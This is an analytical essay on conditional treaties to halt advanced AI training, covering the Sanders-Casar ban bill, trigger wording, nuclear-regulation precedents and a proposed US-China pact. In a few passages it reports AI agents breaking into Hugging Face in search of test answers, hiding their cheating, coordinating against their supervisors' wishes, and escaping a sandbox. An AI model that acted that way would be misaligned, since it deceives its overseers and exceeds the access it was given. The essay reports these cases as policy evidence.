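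An early summary of the plan by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. According to Stan, the bill they introduced covers systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system that only matched people at most tasks would meet the summary's definition but perhaps not the bill's.

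The list of precursors covers much weaker systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and the ban on deployment includes use inside a company. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes several of the traits. The six include:

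| Trait | Do models of 2026 have it? |
|---|---|
| Capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research | Probably. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI |
| Circumventing restrictions to hack into computers | Yes. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Deceiving people | Yes. The same agents tried to hide what they were doing |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Disputed. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted stronger safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule it out |
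| Modifying its own functions | Unclear. Agents can rewrite their own tools and instructions, which may or may not count |

The evidence on deception comes from the July attack. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the agents tried to conceal their cheating and coordination and acknowledged to one another that they were going against what their supervisors had asked.

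Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would punish people for what an AI system could do, even if the system had done no harm. The sponsors say today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research, so by their description the bill would outlaw systems the leading companies already have. The criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and in some cases could be up to 20 years in prison, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Because the ban covers possession, it could extend to anyone who had downloaded a sufficiently capable model.

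In November, Casar also called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, and he thought the bill might attract some Republican support. When an interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the larger bill, but as Reason notes, that bill uses the term only once and never defines it.

The sponsors argue that the danger is too great to leave to the companies. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. He compared the possible harm to Chernobyl or a pandemic. Casar said no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. He also said that the bill would not pause all AI, and that he hoped AI would lead to medical breakthroughs. Fortune reported that several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI,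 endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI and shares the sponsors' worries, praised them for confronting the risk but wanted "a more measured approach".

Sanders and Casar's list would be a poor way to decide which systems are dangerous, although they may be right that the leading companies should stop. For example, a poker program deceives people when it bluffs, but that doesn't make it likely to take over the world.

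### How a conditional treaty could become a ban

Opponents' fear of a permanent ban depends on three assumptions. The first is that drafters would word the trigger so broadly that models would soon meet it. The second is that the body that decides whether the trigger has been met would order halts on weak evidence, because people would blame it for missing a danger but not for raising a false alarm. The third is that nobody would have a duty to lift a halt once it began.

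The bill shows how easily drafters could write such a broad trigger. Sanders and Casar want an immediate stop, so their broad list is not much of a problem for them. But if governments used the same list in a conditional treaty, the dormant period would end on the first day, and members that thought they were preparing for a possible halt would have agreed to an immediate one.

The wording is broad partly because one trait is enough. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of showing each of six traits, and the chances are independent. The chance that it shows at least one is

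1 − 0.7^6 = 88%.

If the treaty required at least three traits, the chance would fall to 26%. Requiring several traits would help less than this suggests, because real traits tend to occur together. For example, a model that is good at hacking is usually good at AI research too. Setting a threshold for each trait would help more. The bill's phrase "greatly accelerate" implies a degree, though it gives no number, but a criterion such as the ability to deceive, with no degree specified, would cover almost any chatbot.

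Barten's article and the 2025 provisions contain no such list, but their vague triggers and Barten's 0.002% limit leave a government just as unsure how soon it would have to halt. Opponents would have a much weaker case against a treaty triggered by a specific, serious event that had not yet happened.

### Who gets blamed for a false alarm

Officials may not follow the rule of halting when p exceeds C / L, because they don't pay the cost of a halt (C) themselves. Suppose people would blame them for the whole loss from a catastrophe (L) if they missed a danger, but for only a fraction f of C if they stopped safe training. Officials who wanted to avoid blame would halt when

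p > f × C / L.

If L is 1,000 times C, the right limit is 0.1%. If f is one tenth, officials would halt at 0.01%, and 9,999 out of 10,000 halts at that level would stop training that would not have led to catastrophe.

The fraction may well be small for a regulator of medicines, since patients rarely find out that a drug they never received would have saved them. It is probably larger for AI, because a halt would stop some of the world's most valuable companies, and their executives, investors and customers would all know whom to blame. But officials might also give the worst outcomes too little weight, because if a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to blame them for missing it.

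Government actions in 2026 gave some support to both views. No government ordered a halt to training after the attack on Hugging Face, but the Trump administration restricted several models with little explanation. Opponents often point to nuclear power, which offers a longer record of how a cautious regulator behaves.

### What the nuclear record shows

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over reactor licensing in January 1975. No American reactor whose first permit application came after that date entered service until 2023. Critics treat this as proof that an overcautious regulator killed an industry.

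The NRC did add costs. NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on an application to certify one design, and the process took six years. The NRC could also change its rules after certifying a design. It certified Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor in 2006, but in 2009 it required new reactors to withstand the impact of a large airliner, so Westinghouse had to redesign the building around the reactor.

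But the industry's decline began before the NRC existed. Electricity companies ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975, and they later cancelled every one they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7% a year for decades, but after the 1973 oil crisis growth fell to between 2% and 3%, so companies no longer needed many of the plants they had planned. High interest rates also made slow projects very expensive. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to stricter rules and more delays, but new orders had already stopped.

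Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, writing in the journal *Joule* in 2020, found that "soft" costs such as supervising workers caused more than half of the increase in reactor construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of this. Safety rules can also raise soft costs by increasing the need for supervision.

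The NRC's later decisions are better evidence that licensing was not the only obstacle. Between 2012 and 2018 it licensed 14 large reactors. Companies started work on four and finished two, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Licensing those two took about four years, and the first entered service 11 years after that. The project cost about $35 billion, up from an original estimate of $14 billion. Many of the other licence holders shelved their plans when natural gas became cheap. NuScale's first customers abandoned their project in November 2023, ten months after the NRC certified the design, because the expected price of its electricity had risen from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour.

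The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) probably made reactors slower and more expensive to build, but weak demand and badly managed construction would have stopped many of them anyway. This only partly reassures proponents of a conditional treaty, because demand for AI is growing very quickly, and an equally cautious AI regulator could prevent much more development than the NRC did.

The comparison with nuclear licensing applies best to rules that require approval for every new system. The NRC must license each reactor before it runs, whereas a conditional treaty would let companies keep building until the trigger body found danger. After the trigger, the treaty would look much more like nuclear licensing.

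Politicians did eventually blame the NRC for being too cautious. In 2024 Congress told it to update its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power, and in 2025, when the NRC was about fifty years old, President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Pressure from AI companies might make a trigger body correct its errors faster, but the nuclear case gives opponents good reason not to rely on that.

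### Nobody's duty to lift the halt

Another of Sanders's bills shows how a temporary measure could become permanent. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of AI data centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. The U.S. Senate (2026) referred the bill to its commerce committee. The bill, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, also requires the new legislation to expressly end the moratorium. Congress could therefore pass the safety laws that the sponsors want and still leave the moratorium in force, and either chamber could prolong it indefinitely by not acting.

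The superintelligence bill has a better rule because its pause ends when the new department has its staff and rules. But if Congress refused to fund the department, it could prolong the pause without voting to extend it.

A temporary international ban can also become nearly permanent, as happened with whaling. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling and promised to review the decision by 1990. Its scientists later developed a method for calculating safe catches, which the commission accepted in 1994. The suspension is still in force because lifting it requires a three-quarters majority and many members now oppose whaling altogether, perhaps with good reason.

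Other research halts have ended. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make influenza and certain other viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after officials had written a procedure for reviewing such experiments. Unlike the US government in this case, a treaty member could not lift a halt alone.

How long a halt lasts would depend heavily on what happens when members disagree. Suppose three governments review a halt after a year, and each independently has a 70% chance of wanting to lift it.

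| Rule at the review | Chance that the halt continues |
|---|---|
| It continues unless all three agree to lift it | 66% |
| The majority decides | 22% |
| It ends unless all three agree to extend it | 3% |

The governments hold the same views in every row, so opponents are right to worry about a treaty that has no rule for lifting a halt. The 2025 provisions have no such rule, but adding one is easier than finding a good trigger.

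### Whether AI development would restart

Even if members lifted the halt on time, investors might not return. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that pausing now would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period of low investment and interest. In this view, Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, drives AI progress over the long run. Investment drives it much faster but depends on momentum, which a pause would destroy.

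The essay argues that markets panic easily, citing the crisis over Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who resigned and returned within two weeks in November. It reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to "if no one builds it, everyone dies", and concludes that never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting even a moderate existential risk.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks a lasting stop is unlikely. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that if the technology is as good as its supporters think, people will not forget about it. She compares people who fear a lasting stop to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. She also suspects that these people trust present society to make good decisions much more than they trust future society.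 She admits the opposing view seems so strange to her that she may be missing something.

Grace similarly argues that the harm from regulating too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating too little. She counts most of the harm from misguided rules as overregulation too, because such rules would often just slow AI down by accident. She was writing about stopping dangerous AI in general, and her argument supports an immediate halt at least as strongly as a conditional one. Her earlier *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) suggested that people consider preventing potentially ruinous machines from being built at least while it was unclear how dangerous they were, which already implies a rough condition for restarting.

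The case for a permanent AI winter has some gaps, because the computation available to developers would keep growing even if spending did not. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years and spending stays flat, developers can afford ten times as much computation after 6.6 years, compared with about 20 months at the fourfold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured up to 2024. Growth in computation would therefore continue at about a quarter of its former speed. Spending might also fall, which would slow progress further. Better algorithms would continue to reduce the computation needed, though probably more slowly if companies laid off their researchers.

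AI has also recovered from earlier "winters", when funding fell sharply in the mid-1970s and late 1980s because the technology had disappointed people. A treaty would halt development of a technology that was working, and companies could still sell their existing models. Moving researchers to products and alignment, as Irving suggests, would also make it easier to restart development. Still, investors have paid for growth, and a company with large debts might not survive on existing products for several years.

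The fear of an AI winter also partly conflicts with the fear of a compute overhang. If investment collapsed, chipmakers would have much less reason to keep making chips that nobody could use. Opponents can reasonably worry about both outcomes, but each makes the other less likely.

The two sides might make more progress by estimating the chance that development never restarts. Call this q, and let V be the loss from never having the technology. If a halt reduces the chance of catastrophe from p to r, it is worthwhile when

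(p − r) × L > C + q × V.

Suppose the halt cuts the risk from 10% to 6%, and its ordinary cost, C, is small enough to ignore. If never building superintelligence would be as bad as the catastrophe, the halt is worthwhile only if q is below 4%. If it would be a tenth as bad, that threshold rises to 40%. Grace thinks q is low and that too little regulation is far more harmful than too much, while wolajacy thinks q is high and V enormous. Neither gives a number for q, and the few precedents don't provide one.

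The length of a halt may also matter more than its permanence to people who care mainly about those alive today. At the death rate Carlsmith uses, about 20% of people now alive would die during a 30-year halt, even if development resumed immediately afterward. Grace's argument that humanity would eventually return to AI does little to reassure people with this concern.

### Narrower triggers and ways out

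Proponents can reduce the danger of a permanent ban by writing a narrower trigger. For example, members could agree to halt after an unauthorised break-in at another organisation that the developer failed to stop within 24 hours, rather than when a model has the capacity to hack into computers. They could also replace the capacity to accelerate AI research with a measured rate of progress, such as four times the 2025 average, lasting for six months. A narrower trigger would miss more real dangers, so pause advocates would probably dislike it. Members could still hold a formal review, without having to halt, when a model showed one of the broader traits.

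An expiry date would put the burden on those who want the halt to continue. A halt might last one year, with each renewal requiring a majority vote and a published explanation. But an expiry date can end a useful measure because politicians cannot agree. The US ban on some semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, lapsed in 2004 when Congress did not renew it. Allowing a majority to extend the halt would reduce that danger, provided the United States and China accepted a treaty under which other countries could outvote them.

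Members should also state what a company must do to restart, which could depend on what triggered the halt. If an agent escaped from its sandbox, the developer might have to close the gap and then let outside experts attack the new defences for 60 days. OpenAI followed a similar but much shorter procedure in September, without the outside experts. The conditions should be fixed before companies spend money on meeting them, as Westinghouse's experience with the NRC shows. Some pause advocates reply that nobody owes companies a list of conditions, since it may be impossible to make the technology safe. That position is coherent, but it is also what opponents mean by a ban waiting to take effect.

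Opponents' objection is strongest for a halt over a model that might resist human control, because the conditions for ending it would be much harder to write. Developers can repair a network filter and test it, but they have no agreed way to show that a highly capable model is trustworthy. The halt would last until alignment research advanced or members decided to accept the remaining risk, and the treaty could not guarantee an end date without ignoring the danger.

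An appeal would help with ordinary mistakes. A company or member government could ask for the evidence to be examined within 60 days by a panel that took no part in the original decision. The halt should continue during the appeal, because time horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.5 in 60 days at METR's rate. If only companies could appeal, the panel would correct unnecessary halts but not failures to halt when needed. Members could avoid this by letting an institute appeal against a decision not to halt, though this would lead to more disputes and let more foreign experts read a company's secrets.

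## Red lines and a pact between the United States and China

If one country halts AI training, developers elsewhere can continue, so rival governments would need to act on the same danger sign. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asked all governments to agree on limits that AI must never cross. A year later Shlomit Wagman, a former anti-money-laundering official, proposed a narrower pact between the United States and China that would not depend on trust.

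### A deadline at the end of 2026

*Global Call for AI Red Lines* appeared on September 22, 2025, during the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026 and to be enforcing them by then. The agreement would build on existing frameworks and company promises, and hold every developer of advanced AI to the same thresholds. Three nonprofits, including the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), organised the call, according to the encyclopedia article *Global call for AI red lines*. The nonprofits also wanted an independent organisation to implement the agreement.

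More than 200 prominent people signed the call when it launched. CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* lists Hinton, Bengio, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among them. The campaign's page *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA* now lists more than 300 people and 90 organisations.

The call does not specify the red lines, although its organisers have suggested examples, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves. Chinese and Western scientists had already proposed specific limits at a 2024 meeting in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* includes one on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. It also states that developers should demonstrate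 convincingly that their systems will not cross these red lines.

A red line forbids something, but it becomes a trigger only if governments also agree who will look for violations and what must stop when one is found. The timing matters too. HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads CeSIA, as saying the goal was to prevent large-scale risks "before they happen". But developers usually learn whether a model can copy itself by testing it after training. To prevent such a model from existing, members would have to stop at some earlier sign, and the call leaves governments to choose that sign.

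Within two days, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally or govern it globally.

Less than four weeks before the deadline, governments have not reached the agreement the call asked for. The UN held the first session of a new dialogue on AI governance in the summer of 2026, but the second is not until May 2027, according to Brookings.

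Countries have made more progress domestically. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* points to frameworks for frontier risks in China and the United Arab Emirates and to new laws in Brazil and South Korea. It concludes that the major powers are beginning to agree on the most catastrophic risks. Such agreement would make a common list of red lines easier to write, but it wouldn't oblige China to stop training because an American institute had found something alarming, or the United States to stop because a Chinese institute had.

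### A pact that does not rely on trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) does not expect the two governments to agree soon on privacy, censorship or military uses of AI. She thinks they need to agree only on preventing catastrophe, because neither would benefit from losing control of systems that can copy themselves, speed up the development of their successors, evade oversight or enable catastrophic biological or cyber harm.

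Under her pact, governments would choose early warning indicators in advance. If these showed that AI was approaching a dangerous capability faster than safeguards could keep up, members would slow or pause specified kinds of development before anyone reached it. Wagman considers this more realistic than a permanent global speed limit. The pact is a conditional treaty with an early trigger. Events in 2026 offer a rough test of her indicators.

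| Warning indicator | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI does a rapidly growing share of AI research | METR thought AI's own research probably explained most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic |
| Models make more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for test answers |
| Models move sharply towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities | OpenAI had early signs that Astra might reach its Critical threshold for cyberattacks |
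| A developer's use of computation rises unusually fast | Unclear, because fast growth has been normal for years |
| Developers adopt practices that leave people less able to see what AI is doing | METR found that OpenAI had not monitored its reinforcement learning runs, though it now does |

An opponent of regulation could fairly conclude that the pact would have required a slowdown already. A company could reply that its safeguards had kept up, and the outcome would depend on who judged that claim. Two rival governments cannot apply words such as "rapid", "sharp" and "unusual" without numbers. Computation is the easiest to quantify, but it is the weakest evidence of danger, since a company might buy chips to serve more customers.

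Wagman's option of slowing down does reduce the harm from a mistake. Suppose a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as a halt. A halt that removed all the risk would then be worthwhile if the risk exceeded 0.1%. A slowdown that did a tenth as much harm as the halt and removed a fifth of the risk would be worthwhile above 0.05%. Members could therefore act on weaker evidence, and a false alarm would be less likely to drive them out of the pact.

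### Making cheating a bad bet

A pact between rivals must also give each government a reason to comply when it suspects the other of cheating. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but she wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that compliance is rational.

Suppose a government gains G if it cheats without being caught, loses F if others catch it, and faces a probability d of detection. It should comply when

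d × F > (1 − d) × G.

To deter cheating, the penalty needs to be only a quarter of the gain if inspectors would catch four cheats in five, but four times the gain if they would catch one in five. No trade penalty may be large enough to deter a government that expects cheating to give it lasting military superiority. But a government that believed the danger was real would see less to gain, since its secret project might escape its own control too.

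Wagman bases her case on the international effort against money laundering. She chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 founded in 1989. In May, Wagman (2026) had already called on governments to build institutions for AI before a catastrophe.

The FATF can't order a government to do anything. Its members review one another's laws, and it publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses, which makes banks and investors wary of them. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund that being listed reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

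That is a substantial penalty, and it doesn't require anybody to trust the country under review. But it is a much less convincing threat to the United States or China. In 2016 the FATF's reviewers gave the United States their lowest grade for its rules on identifying companies' real owners, yet the FATF did not put it on the grey list. Reviews of the same country also come years apart, whereas a secret training run might take months. An AI pact would need faster inspections and a penalty that would still hurt one of the world's two largest economies.

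### Who decides for a sovereign country

Opponents of regulation object that an international trigger body could override decisions that belong to elected governments. President Trump objected more broadly at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026), he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" or anything that would "control and stifle" the technology.

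His objection applies most directly to the independent organisation that the red lines campaign wants. It applies less to the treaty provisions by Scholefield and colleagues, which would leave testing to national institutes, or to MIRI's draft, which gives the United States and China a veto each. These arrangements protect sovereignty by weakening the treaty. If only the American institute can condemn an American model, China has to rely on the United States to be honest, and it would hardly accept that.

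Measurable triggers would partly address the concern about sovereignty. A government that agrees to slow down when a measurement passes a set level has made the main decision itself, and foreign officials only have to confirm the measurement. With a trigger such as "unacceptable risk", those officials would make the decision. This is another reason for governments to settle the trigger before they sign.

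The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections of sites in member countries, but the 1998 US law that put it into effect lets the president refuse one on national security grounds. An AI treaty could have a similar clause, with the halt staying in force during any dispute over a refusal. Without that condition, a government could refuse the inspection that would expose a violation.

Trump's position may leave more room for a deal with one country than for a global body. He rejected "globalist" rules on the same trip when he reached an understanding with Xi about military AI. But a conditional halt would "control" AI whoever negotiated it, and he has not said he would accept one from Beijing.

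### Who would fall behind

The other objection is that a halt would bind the country that complies while its rival catches up. Wagman treats this as the central problem and notes that both countries face it. The United States would lose its advantage if only American companies slowed down, and China would have every reason to abandon the pact if it believed American companies were secretly continuing.

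The wording of the halt matters even if nobody cheats. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones when an American model meets the trigger.

| Rule after the trigger | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Halt only the dangerous model | Loses its lead in about six months | Draws level, then meets the trigger too |
| Halt all frontier training in both countries | Keeps its lead until the halt ends | Stays in second place |
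| Halve the speed of progress in both countries | Keeps its lead, which would now take a year to close | Stays in second place |

Scholefield and colleagues' 2025 provisions use the rule in the top row, so opponents are right that the leader would lose ground. Barten's 2024 treaty avoids this by stopping everyone, but it gives China a good reason not to sign.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib make that argument about pacing in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026). They think China will refuse any deal that puts it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

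A threat of this kind makes refusing a deal worse for China. Suppose, in invented units, that China values an unrestricted race at 60 and a deal that keeps it second at 45. It will refuse the deal unless refusing would lose it more than 15 in trade. If better terms raised the deal's value to 55, the threatened loss would only have to exceed 5. Trade pressure therefore works best with an offer that lets China catch up to an agreed ceiling, though Americans who want to keep their lead would dislike such an offer.

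China can also retaliate. It restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). And the United States already restricts its best-known source of leverage, advanced AI chips, without offering to relax the rules in return for AI safety. It kept chip controls out of the September talks about AI incidents, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November it tightened them again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. AsiaOne reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China had ordered few of the chips it was still allowed to buy while it built its own. He thought its chipmakers were probably many years behind. If so, the threat of chip restrictions will remain useful for some time, but it also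 gives China a strong reason to catch up sooner.

Trade threats could also confirm a suspicion that already makes a deal harder. China-US Focus reports that the American-led framework for AI is widely seen in China as an exclusive club of rules and alliances. Comparisons with the Cold War, which Amodei and others use to show that rivals can agree on limits, may not help. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes how an American columnist mentioned nuclear coordination between Washington and Moscow to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." It was a single remark, but it shows how a Chinese negotiator might take an offer of mutual restraint as a Cold War tactic for winning.

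A column in Jewish World Review argues that China already takes the risks seriously. The number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety published each month rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. According to the column, the harder task is to persuade Chinese officials that safety is not a pretext for holding their country back. It suggests that each side let the other see more of what it is doing. Wagman would agree that visibility is a more realistic aim than trust.

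Detecting cheating early would also limit what a compliant country could lose. With a six-month lead and an exit clause, the United States could discover Chinese cheating after three months, restart its own training and probably still be ahead. If discovery took nine months, the United States would already have lost its lead. Opponents can add that journalists, courts and shareholders would quickly expose an American company that cheated, while a Chinese project would be easier to hide. This is a serious difficulty for the treaty, because China would have to accept more inspections than it might think fair to compensate.

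### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The two presidents have met three times in 2026 and produced several agreements about AI, none of which would slow its development. After their September meeting in Washington, they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

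The two governments used different names for the subject. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese statement called it AI throughout (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The difference matters because a treaty that halted work on "superintelligence" would need a definition that did not include every chatbot.

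The incident channel comes closest to being part of a conditional treaty. Bessent described it as a direct way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents. He also expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. However, public statements did not explain which incidents would count, who would staff the channel, or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

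The channel also can't work faster than companies report incidents to their own governments, and OpenAI was slow to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. It could become the warning system for a halt if it had a published list of incidents and a deadline for companies to report them.

In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination on the security risks of AI and for keeping it under human control at all times, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In July, he had asked for shared rules and technical standards. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism. China's public position is friendlier to international rules than Trump's, but support for human control is not a promise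 to stop training.

The understanding on military AI is broader than an earlier one. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). Bessent said the new understanding covered all major military operations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote on November 28 that neither side had explained how the new understanding would work. Bessent said the two countries' competition over AI would not affect it. A halt would be much harder to separate from that competition, because it would restrict the development they are competing over.

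Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander of the Brookings Institution think the talks should be regular technical exchanges rather than anything like arms control, because they expect contact to build trust, according to PYMNTS. Wagman would rather design a pact for governments that never come to trust each other. The two approaches are compatible for now, because governments will have to compare their tests before they can agree on warning indicators. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when tariffs will also be on the agenda.

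### Whether distant red lines ask too little

Pause advocates think an agreement on distant red lines would require too little, because governments could satisfy much of the public demand for an agreement by banning uses of AI that they don't want anyway, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons. Politicians could then claim to have dealt with the danger, even though no company would have to stop training a model.

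The complaint is weaker against Wagman's pact, which requires members to slow down before they reach a dangerous capability. But pause advocates can still object that the evidence she would look for already exists. A government that accepts her indicators and then sets the threshold for each just above the present level gains time to race. MIRI's draft avoids this by starting with limits on training, but governments that have struggled to define an incident would have to accept far more than they would under Wagman's pact.

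Proponents can reply that weak agreements sometimes lead to strong ones. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer did not limit any chemicals, but governments agreed on the first binding cuts in Montreal two and a half years later, and in 1990 they agreed to phase out the main ones completely. That was quick for diplomacy, but if AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about 300-fold in two and a half years. Even if the trend slowed a great deal, a red lines agreement that left the duty to halt for later talks might not settle it until after the models it was meant to prevent had been built.
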